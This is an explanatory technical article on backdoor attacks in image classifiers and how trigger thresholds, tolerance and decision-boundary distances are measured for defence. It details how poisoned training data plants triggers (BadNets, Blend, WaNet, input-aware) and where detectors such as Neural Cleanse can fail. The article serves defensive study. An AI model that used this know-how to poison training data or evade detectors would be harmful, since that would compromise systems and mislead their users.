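# Trigger Perturbation Thresholds and Decision Boundaries in Backdoor Defence

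## What are a backdoor, a trigger and a decision boundary?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a machine-learning model. It is activated by a particular pattern in the input, called the trigger, and without the trigger the model works as its users expect. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the best-known early demonstration in *BadNets*. They trained a detector of American road signs to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note appeared on it. This worked on 90.3% of the stop signs in their test set. When they photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it stuck on it, the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On signs without a sticker, the model's average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained without the backdoor, so a customer who tested it on ordinary photographs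 would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

Researchers also call backdoors trojans. A model with a planted backdoor is a trojaned model, and a model from the same training without the backdoor is a clean model. Backdoors are a practical worry because few organisations collect all their own data and train all their own models. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a multi-year programme on backdoors called TrojAI. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe trojans as dormant during normal testing and consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it relies on.

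### Scores, boundaries and distances

A classifier takes an input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, and returns a score for each possible label. Its answer is the label with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two labels have equal scores. The margin is the gap between the top two scores, so it is zero at the boundary.

For example, suppose a classifier labels four-pixel greyscale images "bright" or "dark", and each pixel has a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The score for "bright" is the average pixel value, and the score for "dark" is one minus that average. An image with every pixel at 0.4 scores 0.4 for "bright" and 0.6 for "dark", so its label is "dark" and its margin is 0.2. The decision boundary is where the scores tie, which happens when the pixel values add up to 2. This image's values add up to 1.6, so adding a total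 of 0.4 puts it on the boundary, and adding more than 0.4 changes its label to "bright".

How big is such a change? That depends on the norm, the rule for turning a list of pixel changes into a single length. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel. Here are two ways of carrying the four-pixel image to the boundary:

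| Change | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every pixel brighter by 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| One pixel brighter by 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two changes are equally long in L1, but in L-infinity the second is four times as long as the first. Boundary distance, the length of the smallest change that alters an input's label, is therefore defined only for a given norm.

The margin is a poor measure of distance to the boundary. A second classifier could give the same grey image 0.9 for "dark" and still switch labels at the same average brightness. Its margin would be 0.8 instead of 0.2, though the image would be just as far from the boundary. In the toy example, a line of arithmetic gives this distance. But a colour photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and a neural network's boundary curves through that space, so one generally has to search for the nearest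 point on the boundary.

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

The usual way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning. Gu and colleagues first tried it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They picked a random share of the training images, added copies with a trigger in the bottom right corner, gave those copies the label the attacker wanted (the target label), and retrained the network on the mixture. Training pushes the network to fit both kinds of image, so it learns to read digits from the ordinary ones and learns from the altered copies that the trigger overrides the digit.

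In one version of their attack, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel as the trigger and tested all 90 pairings of a true digit with a different target digit. The backdoored network's error rate on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data, and at most 0.09% of triggered images did not get the target label. An attack can work when only a tiny part of the training data is poisoned. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) achieved a success rate above 90% with only about 50 poisoned images in a face-recognition set of around 600,000.

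Anyone who looks through the data can spot a relabelled image, such as a stop sign labelled "speed limit", so some attackers leave the labels correct. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) uses the common names for the two variants, calling an attack dirty-label if the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned examples and clean-label if the original labels stay.

Two numbers decide whether a backdoor has taken. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the model labels correctly, and it should match that of a clean model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label, with one exclusion that *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) builds into the formula:

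$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\right]$$

Here $T$ applies the trigger to an input $x$ whose true label is $y$, $f$ is the trained model and $t$ is the target label. The condition on the right excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. Without it, a perfectly accurate clean model with ten equally common classes would score 10% just by classifying the target class correctly. Chen and colleagues also measure the success rate with a wrong pattern in place of the right one, which bears on how exact a trigger must be. They hold that this rate should be 0% for an effective attack.

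### Four kinds of trigger

Triggers differ in how they alter an image, and four designs are common. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested these four in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*.

The patch, from *BadNets*, overwrites a few pixels with a fixed pattern and leaves the rest of the image alone.

The overlay, known as Blend, comes from Chen and colleagues. It mixes a whole second picture $k$ faintly into the image $x$, giving $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha k$, where $\alpha$ is the share of the second picture. They found that the ASR rises with $\alpha$, so one can vary the trigger's strength and look for the value of $\alpha$ at which the label flips.

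The trigger in *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) is a fixed, smooth warp that bends the image very slightly without adding new content. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the backdoored model had a clean accuracy of 94.15% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.55%. When Nguyen and Tran randomly altered the warp, the model gave the correct label 93.55% of the time.

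An input-specific trigger is a different pattern for every image. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), a second network generates each pattern from the image it will be applied to. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored model had a clean accuracy of 94.65% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.32%, but when Nguyen and Tran applied a pattern made for one image to another, the model still gave the correct label in 88.16% of cases.

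The choice of norm affects all of these. On a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, a white three-by-three patch on a black corner has an L-infinity length of 1 and an L2 length of 3. An overlay that shifts each of the 1,024 pixels by 0.1 has an L-infinity length of 0.1, a tenth of the patch's, but an L2 length of 3.2, slightly more than the patch's. Abad and colleagues state a general bound for Blend, which is that no pixel can change by more than $\alpha$ when pixel values lie between 0 and 1. They add that for spatial triggers such as the warp, one cannot always name a distance by which the change is small. For example, shifting a sharp edge by one pixel can turn black pixels white without a viewer noticing.

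### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model mislabels it. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as bugs in non-malicious models, whereas a backdoor is something an attacker introduces. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains that the maker of an adversarial example has to search for a perturbation that works against a finished model, usually with many queries, while a backdoor attacker chooses the pattern beforehand and needs no search. However, the backdoor attacker needs access to training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

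The distinction is clear when a model's history is known, but it can be hard to draw from the finished model alone. Researchers have found universal perturbations, single small changes that alter the labels of many images, in models nobody tampered with, and from the outside such a change looks much like a trigger. Reese and colleagues report a related problem they call "natural" trojans. A network may learn from its data to associate cows with grassy backgrounds, for instance, and an attacker can potentially exploit that shortcut as if someone had planted it. A small pattern that flips many labels is therefore weak evidence of tampering on its own. To interpret it, one has to know how small such patterns get in clean models.

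Both attacks move an input across a decision boundary, so a defender can use the attacker's algorithms too. An algorithm that searches for the smallest adversarial change returns, if it succeeds, a point on the far side of the boundary. The length of that change is an upper limit on the boundary distance, because a better search might find a shorter way across. When the same algorithm starts from a triggered input, it searches for the smallest change that moves the input back out of the target label.

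Whether a change to an image crosses a decision boundary depends as much on the change's direction as on its length. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a short step in the right direction can cross a boundary that random steps of the same length almost never reach. Abad and colleagues use this to explain how a trigger can be a small change to an image even though most other changes of that size leave the model's prediction unchanged.

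### What a defender has to work with

What a defender can measure depends on what they have access to, which depends largely on whether an outsider supplied the dataset, the training or the finished model. Li and colleagues distinguish these three situations. A user who took only a dataset from an outsider still controls everything else, and can inspect the data or clean it before training. A user who rented a training service can examine and modify the model it returns and still has their own data, but could not see what the service did with that data. A user who adopts a finished model may have its files, or may only be able to send it inputs over the internet. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because organisations that acquire them from vendors or public repositories can often see little or none of the training data.

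The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, are the most useful thing to have for measuring distances to the boundary. They let a defender compute gradients, which show how each pixel affects each score and so point towards the boundary. DeepFool, a widely used method, treats the network as locally linear and uses that approximation to construct the change to the input. A defender who sees only labels can still find the boundary by trying inputs on either side of it, but this takes more queries. According to NIST, recent attacks that work from a model's outputs typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, though this is the number needed to find a crossing, and finding the shortest one may take more. Both approaches need a starting point, and a few clean images are enough. Most users have some, if only to check that the model works.

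With these materials, a defence can do one of three jobs. It can flag triggered inputs as they arrive. STRIP, for example, superimposes other images on each input and flags the input if the predicted label stays the same. A defence can also scan a model before anyone uses it. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to clean images, then checks whether one label's pattern is abnormally small. Finally, a defence can repair the model, as Fine-Pruning does by removing neurons that stay inactive on clean images and retraining what is left. Reese and colleagues judge that searching for the trigger was arguably the most successful way of scanning in TrojAI's competitions, but they describe removing a trojan without harming normal performance as an unsolved scientific problem.

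Clean accuracy doesn't help distinguish trojaned models from clean ones, because a competent attacker keeps it at a normal level. A defence based on distances to the decision boundary can work only if planting a backdoor measurably changes those distances. It might, because poisoned training gives the model an additional way to reach the target label. This could bring the boundary closer to clean images or place triggered images unusually deep inside the target label's region. But clean models also differ from one another, and that variation could hide the effect.

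## What is a perturbation threshold, and how is it measured?

Papers on backdoors use words like "threshold", "radius" and "robustness" for several different quantities. One is how strongly the trigger must be applied to a clean input before the label flips. Another is how much a full trigger must be altered before it stops working. A third ignores the trigger and measures the smallest change of any kind that alters the label. These measurements can move in opposite directions in the same model, so anyone testing whether a backdoor changes distances to the decision boundary has to choose which distance to measure.

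### Activation threshold, trigger tolerance and boundary distance

The activation threshold is the fraction of the trigger's full strength at which a clean input first receives the target label. Let $T_\lambda(x)$ be the input $x$ with the trigger at a fraction $\lambda$ of full strength, so that $T_0(x)$ is the clean input and $T_1(x)$, or simply $T(x)$, is the ordinary triggered one. With $f$ for the model and $t$ for the target label, the activation threshold is

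$$\lambda^*(x) = \min\{\lambda \ge 0 : f(T_\lambda(x)) = t\}$$

For a patch or an overlay, increasing $\lambda$ moves the image along a straight line from the clean version to the triggered one. For a warp, $\lambda$ scales how far each part of the image moves, so the path through pixel space is curved. In a clean model, the target label usually doesn't appear between 0 and 1, so the probe returns either nothing or a value above 1. A clean model can still flip, for example when the target label is "frog" and the overlay is a strong enough picture of a frog.

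Trigger tolerance is the smallest change to the trigger itself that stops it working:

$$\tau(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : f(T(x)+\delta) \ne t,\ \delta = 0 \text{ outside the trigger}\}$$

A clean model normally has no trigger tolerance to measure, because it has no working trigger to break. A program that only checks whether the label changes will still return a number. This is how much one has to alter the patch area to move the image away from the label the clean model gave it, which is usually the correct one. It can't be compared with a trojaned model's tolerance, because it is the distance out of a different label.

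For boundary distance, the change can go in any direction:

$$d(x) = \min\{\|r\| : f(x+r) \ne f(x)\}$$

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) calls the boundary distance of an input $x$ the robustness of the classifier at $x$. Every input has a boundary distance in every model, with or without a trigger, so we can use it to compare clean and trojaned models directly. *Odyssey* (Edraki, Karim and colleagues, 2020) averages this distance over a dataset and calls the result the classifier margin, which is different from the margin between two scores.

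The nearest boundary may lead to any label. Suppose a clean image is 0.2 from the region labelled "cat" and 1.5 from the target label's region, and a backdoor shortens the second distance to 0.9. The distance to the nearest boundary is still 0.2. Someone looking for a backdoor may therefore want to measure the distance to each label $t$ separately, by replacing the condition $f(x+r) \ne f(x)$ with $f(x+r) = t$ and repeating the search for every possible $t$.

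### A worked example

In a simple example, the input has two numbers, $x_1$ for the ordinary content and $x_2$ for the trigger. The model computes the score $x_1 + a x_2$ and gives the target label when the score is positive. The weight $a$ is how much the model relies on the trigger. A clean input has $x_1 = -2$ and $x_2 = 0$, and the trigger sets $x_2$ to 1.

With $a = 5$, the score at trigger strength $\lambda$ is $-2 + 5\lambda$. It reaches zero at $\lambda = 0.4$, which is the activation threshold. At full strength the score is 3, and lowering $x_2$ by 0.6 brings it back to zero, so the tolerance is 0.6. Because the score is linear, the L2 boundary distance is the absolute value of the score divided by the length of the weight vector, $\sqrt{1+a^2} = 5.1$. The distance is $2/5.1 = 0.39$ for the clean input and $3/5.1 = 0.59$ for the triggered one. The table also shows a clean model,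 whose weight on $x_2$ is only 0.1, and a trojaned model with a weaker backdoor.

| | Clean model, a = 0.1 | Trojaned, a = 3 | Trojaned, a = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation threshold | 20 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| Trigger tolerance | none | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| Boundary distance, clean input | 1.99 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Boundary distance, triggered input | 1.89 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

Both backdoors bring the boundary much closer to the clean input, but the triggered input is farther from the boundary than the clean one when $a = 5$ and nearer when $a = 3$. Each input's distance from the boundary is the size of its score divided by the same norm of the weight vector, so comparing the scores is enough. The clean input's score has size 2 and the triggered input's score is $a - 2$, so the triggered input is farther only if $a$ is above 4. This condition is equivalent to an activation threshold below one half,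 and it is the same in any norm.

The trigger works as soon as $a$ exceeds 2. If the attacker's training stopped at $a = 3$, the backdoor would work every time on this input, but a defender who expected triggered inputs to lie unusually far from the boundary would miss it. Real networks have curved boundaries, so the factor of one half doesn't hold exactly for them. Whether triggered inputs lie farther from the boundary still depends on how heavily the model weights the trigger, which can't be inferred from a high attack success rate (ASR).

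In the table, the activation threshold and the tolerance add up to 1 for both trojaned models because the trigger is a single number, which can be weakened in only one way. If the trigger instead set two numbers, $x_2$ and $x_3$, to 1, and the score were $x_1 + 4x_2 + x_3$, the activation threshold would still be 0.4. Fading the trigger uniformly until it fails would then be a change of length $0.6 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.85$. Lowering $x_2$ by 0.71 and $x_3$ by 0.18 would also break the trigger, with a change of length 0.73. With hundreds of trigger pixels, the gap between uniform fading and the most damaging change can be far larger.

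### Searching for the boundary

Bisection is the simplest way to find a neural network's boundary, and it suits the activation threshold. The search starts with strength 0, at which the input does not get the target label, and strength 1, at which it does. Each step tests the midpoint and keeps the half in which only one end gives the target label. With $a = 5$, the target label appears at 0.5 and 0.4375 but not at 0.25 or 0.375, so the threshold lies between 0.375 and 0.4375. After ten halvings, the interval is less than 0.001 wide.

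Bisection is reliable only if the label changes once along the line. If the label changes to the target, back, and then to the target again, bisection may find the last crossing instead of the first. Testing a set of evenly spaced strengths beforehand, for example twenty, reduces this risk.

The same method works along any line. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) bisected along random directions around photographs from CIFAR-10. They kept only crossings at valid pixel values, which left results for as few as 40% of the directions for their ordinarily trained network. Leaving out the rest probably makes the boundary look closer than it is along an average direction, because those lines left the range of valid images before reaching a crossing.

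To find the shortest way to the boundary, one also needs a direction. DeepFool gets it from the gradient. With two labels and a score $f$ that is zero at the boundary, each step is

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

This is the exact shortest route if the boundary is flat. In the worked example with $a = 5$, one step moves the clean input by 0.077 in $x_1$ and 0.385 in $x_2$, onto the boundary. If the boundary is curved, the step lands near it, and the algorithm recomputes the gradient and steps again. For example, with a single number $x = 3$ and the score $x^2 - 1$, the steps go to 1.67, 1.13 and 1.01, approaching the boundary at 1 without crossing it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore lengthen the total change by 2% to cross the boundary. With more than two labels, the algorithm estimates the distance to each rival label and steps towards the nearest. It calculates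 each distance by dividing the gap between the current label's score and the rival's by the length of the difference between their gradients.

DeepFool is greedy, taking the step that looks best each time, and its inventors state that it may not find the shortest change. They compared it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step and moves every pixel up or down by the same amount. They measured the L2 length of each change as a percentage of the image's own L2 length. On GoogLeNet, a network for ImageNet photographs, the average was 0.19% with DeepFool and 4.7% with FGSM. On CaffeNet, another ImageNet network, it was 0.27% with DeepFool and 3.5% with FGSM. CaffeNet therefore appears more robust than GoogLeNet when measured with DeepFool, but less robust when measured with FGSM. Part of the difference between the methods comes from the set-up, because the FGSM tests used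 a single step size for the whole dataset, large enough to change 90% of the labels, and the result was measured in L2. Still, if the choice of method can reverse the order of two clean models, it could also create or hide a difference between a clean model and a trojaned one.

Projected gradient descent works from a budget. It asks whether there is a change of length at most $\varepsilon$ that alters the label. The steps are as follows:

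1. Start at the input, or at a random point within $\varepsilon$ of it.
2. Take a small step in the direction that most increases the model's loss on the current label.
3. If the total change is now longer than $\varepsilon$, move to the nearest point that is within the budget, and clip any pixel value that has left the valid range.
4. Check the label, and repeat until it changes or the steps run out.

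Bisecting over $\varepsilon$ turns this into a distance. In the worked example with $a = 5$, the search succeeds at 0.5 and fails at 0.3, and repeatedly halving the interval leads to 0.39. In a real network a failure is less informative, because the search may have missed a change that works. A related approach drops the budget and adds a penalty for the length of the change to the quantity being minimised. Paiton and colleagues did this and used bisection to set the size of the penalty.

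These methods can work poorly when the model is very confident, as it often is on triggered inputs. The usual loss function flattens out as confidence approaches 100%, and if the computer rounds the confidence to exactly 1, the gradient is zero and the search doesn't move. This numerical problem makes the measured distance to the boundary too long. Computing gradients from the raw scores, before the model converts them to probabilities, avoids it.

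A user who sees only labels cannot compute a gradient, but *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) estimates one from the labels. The method starts from any input with a different label, such as another photograph, and bisects the line between it and the original to find a point on the boundary. It tries many tiny random steps from that point and checks the label after each. It then adds up the steps that land on the other label's side and subtracts the rest, which gives an estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The method moves the point a little way in that direction, into the other label's region, and bisects back towards the original to find a new boundary point. It repeats this process, and each round usually brings the boundary point closer to the original input.

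An earlier method, Boundary Attack, also walked along the boundary with random steps, but it discarded every step that landed on the wrong side. HopSkipJump uses those steps in its estimate and so needs fewer queries. *PopSkipJump* (2021), which adapts the method to classifiers with random outputs, gives the precision at which HopSkipJump stops bisecting. For an image of 3,072 numbers, each bisection takes about 18 halvings to reach that precision, so most of the queries go into estimating the direction. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that, if the boundary is smooth enough and the gradient is exact, the procedure converges to a point where the line back to the original image meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest boundary point has this property, but points farther away can have it too.

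DeepFool, projected gradient descent, HopSkipJump and bisection along a fixed line all give upper bounds on the true boundary distance. For a patch or an overlay, the activation threshold multiplied by the length of the trigger cannot be less than the clean input's boundary distance. Likewise, the tolerance cannot be less than the triggered input's boundary distance in the same norm. Exact methods exist, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, reported that none had scaled past small networks with about 100,000 activations.

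### Noise and the certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's own method gives a bound from the other side. One adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel, and records the label that the model gives to each noisy copy. The smoothed classifier is a new classifier whose answer is the most common of these labels. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Then the smoothed classifier provably gives the same answer everywhere within an L2 distance of

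$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33, because 99% of the distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. By symmetry, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is $-2.33$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the certified radius is $0.25 \times 4.65$, or about 1.16.

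The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. Among all classifiers that give label A to 99% of the noisy copies, the most fragile has a flat boundary 2.33 standard deviations away, which is 1.16 when $\sigma = 0.5$. If the input moves straight towards that boundary by less than 1.16, more than half of the noisy copies still fall on A's side, so A remains the most common label. Any other classifier with the same $p_A$ gives label A to at least as large a share of the noisy copies after the same move. Cohen and colleagues also show that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these two probabilities alone.

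*Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) explains that the certified radius is a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's boundary distance. It guarantees nothing about the original model, which could assign another label to a small region 0.01 away from the input. If less than 1% of the noisy copies fall in that region, the certified radius could still be 1.16.

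*MDTD* (Rajabi, Niu and colleagues, 2023) is a defence that detects triggered inputs by their distance from the decision boundary. It defines the certified radius as the radius of the largest ball around an input in which the network itself keeps the same label, which is the network's boundary distance. The paper approximates this radius from a small number of noisy copies of the input, so the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the boundary distance. It uses this approximation to motivate the method, but the detector itself relies on FGSM, an iterated version of FGSM or, for users who see only the model's outputs, HopSkipJump.

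The number of noisy copies also limits the radius one can certify. If all $n$ copies get the same label, one can be 99.9% confident only that $p_A$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$. For 100 copies this bound is 0.933, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the largest radius one can certify is 0.75, however far away the boundary is. For 100,000 copies the largest radius is about 1.9. In Rajabi and colleagues' table of approximate radii for triggered images, the average 0.893 appears for several triggers on four of the five datasets, with almost no spread between images. This looks like the same kind of limit. If so, the true radii could be larger, and one can't use the table to compare those triggers.

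### Why random noise and worst-case changes disagree

Suppose an input lies at distance $d$ from a flat boundary, and we add Gaussian noise with $\sigma = d$. Only the noise component perpendicular to the boundary affects the label. This component has standard deviation $d$, so it carries about 16% of the noisy copies across the boundary, where they get a different label.

For an image of 3,072 numbers, though, the noise has a total length of about $\sqrt{3072} \times d$, or $55d$. Random noise of this length fails to cross the boundary 84% of the time, even though a deliberate change only slightly longer than $d$ always crosses it. Noise shrunk to a length of about $d$ would cross only on a draw 55 standard deviations from the mean, which in practice never happens. The gap between the length of the noise and the length of the deliberate change grows with the size of the image. Cohen and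 colleagues used $\sigma = 0.5$ to certify an L2 radius of 1 on ImageNet, and noise of that strength has a length of about 194 on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

So when a model keeps its label under heavy noise, the boundary may still be very close. If the boundary is flat, the two measurements agree after conversion. The 16% gives $p_A = 0.84$, and the formula for the certified radius then gives exactly $d$. Cohen and colleagues prove this agreement for any linear classifier with two labels.

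Real boundaries are close to an image in dozens of directions at once, so they are not single flat surfaces. Paiton and colleagues looked for the nearest crossing from each of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, then for the nearest crossing perpendicular to that direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. With one flat boundary, the search would fail after the first direction, because every perpendicular line would run parallel to the boundary and never meet it. Instead, the distances grew slowly, and in the ordinarily trained network even the change along the fiftieth direction was barely visible. Fifty directions are still a very small share of the 3,072 possible, so random noise points mostly in other directions.

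The same applies to the direction of a trigger, so noise tests are a poor way to find out whether a small change would move a clean input to the target label. They are more useful for testing whether the model still assigns the target label to triggered inputs under ordinary disturbances.

### Effective radius and exclusivity

Two published measures describe how exact a trigger must be. *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) defines one of them, the trigger effective radius, as the smallest change within the trigger's area that alters the label of a triggered input, averaged over a dataset. This is the same as trigger tolerance. The paper estimates it for ten attacks on CIFAR-10 using L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm that uses gradients.

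The definition suits a patch, which has a clear area. However, one of the ten attacks, WaNet, warps the whole image. If the whole image counts as the trigger's area, the search can change any pixel, and the effective radius is the boundary distance of the triggered input. For a nine-pixel patch, the search can change only those nine pixels, so it generally needs a larger change to leave the target label. A larger effective radius for a patch than for a warp may therefore reflect the smaller search area as well as a more tolerant backdoor.

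Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BELT*, look for the largest change to the trigger after which it still works, $\delta_{max}$. They compare it with the largest change that the pixel range allows, $\delta_b$, which moves every trigger pixel to whichever end of the range is farther away. Their exclusivity score, which they average over 100 triggered inputs, is

$$\text{Excl} = 1 - \left(\frac{\|\delta_{max}\|_2}{\|\delta_b\|_2}\right)^{(t_{max}-t_{min})\sqrt{N}}$$

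where $N$ is the number of pixels in the trigger and $t_{min}$ and $t_{max}$ are the lowest and highest values they can take. A score of 0 means that even the largest possible change leaves the trigger working, and a score near 1 means that only something very close to the original trigger works.

A backdoor can have both a small effective radius and low exclusivity, because the radius depends on the most damaging direction of change, while exclusivity depends on the most harmless one. In the worked example with $a = 5$, suppose $x_2$ can take any value from 0 to 2. Lowering $x_2$ from 1 by 0.6 breaks the trigger, so the tolerance is 0.6. Raising it from 1 to 2, the largest change the range allows, leaves the trigger working. The ratio is therefore 1 and the exclusivity is 0, the same score as a trigger that no change can break.

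Search errors also bias the two measures in opposite directions. If L-BFGS misses the smallest damaging change, the effective radius comes out too large and the backdoor looks more tolerant than it is. The ratio comes out too small when Qiu and colleagues' search misses the largest harmless change, which makes the backdoor look more exact than it is. This second error is a real risk, since Qiu and colleagues report that their first, simpler search often got stuck on poor solutions. They improved it by steering the change towards $\delta_b$ and adjusting the weights in the search so that the target label scores only just above the others.

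The exponent in the exclusivity formula is meant to account for different trigger sizes, and it strongly affects the score. The table shows the score when the largest harmless change is always 90% of the largest possible change.

| Trigger | Pixels | Pixel range | Exponent | Exclusivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 by 3 patch | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0.27 |
| 6 by 6 patch | 36 | 1 | 6 | 0.47 |
| Whole 32 by 32 image | 1,024 | 1 | 32 | 0.97 |
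| Faint overlay on the whole image | 1,024 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.29 |

All four triggers tolerate the same fraction of the possible change, but their scores range from 0.27 to 0.97. The exponent equals the L2 length of a change that moves every trigger pixel across its full range, which is why the faint overlay scores about the same as the small patch. A trigger that covers the whole image at full range scores close to 1 even though it tolerates almost any change.

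The score also depends on the units. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 rather than 0 to 1, the exponent is 255 times as large and even the 3 by 3 patch scores almost exactly 1. The plain ratio of the two lengths has neither problem, so it is better for comparing triggers of different sizes.

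## How much can a trigger change and still work?

Most ordinary triggers keep working after large changes, but whether a trigger survives depends a lot on the direction of the change. A patch can still work after every pixel in it has moved to the far end of its range, yet a similar patch often fails when the whole image has lower contrast.

### Ten attacks on CIFAR-10

Zhu and colleagues compared the trigger tolerance of ten attacks on CIFAR-10, using two standard image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. The attacks included the *BadNets* patch, a blended overlay, WaNet's warp, and Composite, whose trigger mixes features that already occur in ordinary images. They averaged the tolerance over all training and test images.

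For comparison, Zhu and colleagues also searched for the smallest change to the same pixels that would alter the clean image's label. The ratio of the first average to the second was 1.97 for an attack called SIM and above 2 for the other nine. Moving a triggered image out of the target label therefore took a change about twice as large, or more, as moving a clean image out of its own label. They conclude that backdoors often tolerate noise better than the model's ordinary task does. One sentence in their paper states the opposite, but it conflicts with these ratios and with the rest of their discussion.

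The ratio doesn't quite support that conclusion, because both searches ran on the trojaned model, where the backdoor has already made the trigger's area unusually influential. In the toy model, the score is $x_1 + a x_2$, the clean input has $x_1 = -2$, and the trigger raises $x_2$ from 0 to 1. With $a = 6$, raising $x_2$ by 0.33 flips the clean input, and lowering it by 0.67 from full strength breaks the trigger. The ratio is 2, which makes the backdoor look tolerant, but only because the backdoor made the clean input so easy to flip. In the clean model, where $a = 0.1$, flipping that input through $x_2$ alone would take a change of 20. Comparing a backdoor with an undisturbed ordinary task would require running the second search on a clean model too.

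In the toy model, the ratio equals $(1-\lambda^*)/\lambda^*$, where $\lambda^*$ is the activation threshold, so a ratio of 2 means that the trigger starts to work at a third of its full strength. If real networks behaved the same way, nine of the ten triggers would work at a third of full strength or less. The true thresholds may be higher, because two errors can inflate the ratio. A clean image can flip to a label other than the target, which shortens the distance the second search finds, and the first search may overestimate its distance because gradients can vanish on triggered images.

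### Tolerance and detection

For each attack, Zhu and colleagues trained ten clean and ten trojaned models and tested how well Neural Cleanse distinguished them. They measured this by the AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random trojaned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 50%. Attacks with more tolerant triggers were generally easier to detect ($r^2 = 0.60$), as would be expected if gradient search finds a broad target more easily than a narrow one.

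The correlation is based on only ten data points, one per attack. An $r^2$ of 0.60 means a correlation of 0.77, and if we treat the attacks as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.9. Tolerance might therefore account for anywhere from less than a tenth to almost nine tenths of the variation in detection.

The detection scores are also noisy. With ten models on each side and a true AUC of 80%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. In a separate comparison of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, Zhu and colleagues report AUCs for Neural Cleanse from 65.2% to 79.9%, a range of only about 15 points. Random noise in the scores usually weakens a correlation, so the true correlation could be stronger than the measured one.

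Trigger size is a bigger problem for the interpretation, because size alone may explain some of the correlation. Neural Cleanse looks for patterns that cover few pixels, so it finds small patches more easily, whatever their tolerance. Small patches also tend to get larger tolerance values, because the search can alter fewer pixels. Triggers that cover the whole image are harder for Neural Cleanse to find and tend to get smaller tolerance values. Testing patches of equal size that differ only in tolerance would separate the effect of tolerance from that of size.

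### The largest harmless change

Qiu and colleagues measured exclusivity on four standard attacks. An exclusivity score of 0% means the trigger still works even after the largest possible change. Blended overlays a Hello Kitty picture at 20% strength, ISSBA hides a different faint pattern in each image, and IAD is Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB (traffic signs) | TinyImageNet |
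| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets patch, 6 by 6 pixels | 0.00% | 0.00% | 34.01% |
| Blended | 0.99% | 3.92% | 29.27% |
| IAD | 6.18% | 14.84% | 38.19% |
| ISSBA | 21.98% | 23.34% | 43.00% |

On CIFAR-10, the largest change to the patch that Qiu and colleagues found would still leave the backdoor working had an L2 length of 7.76. A 6 by 6 colour patch contains 108 values, so this is a typical change of 0.75 per value on a scale from 0 to 1. The patch was a block of random pixels, and if its values were spread evenly over the range, moving each one to the farther end would be a typical change of 0.76. The backdoor therefore survived nearly the largest possible change, which turns the light parts of the patch dark and the dark parts light. The altered patch has the same place and size but stronger contrasts, so the network may have learned to respond to a block with strong contrasts in that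 place rather than to the particular pattern.

This result depends on a good search. When Qiu and colleagues left out the step that steers the change towards the far end of the pixel range, the search stopped at a length of 5.13 on the same kind of backdoor. With the exponent of 6 for a 36-pixel patch, that length would have given an exclusivity of about 92%, compared with 0% from the better search.

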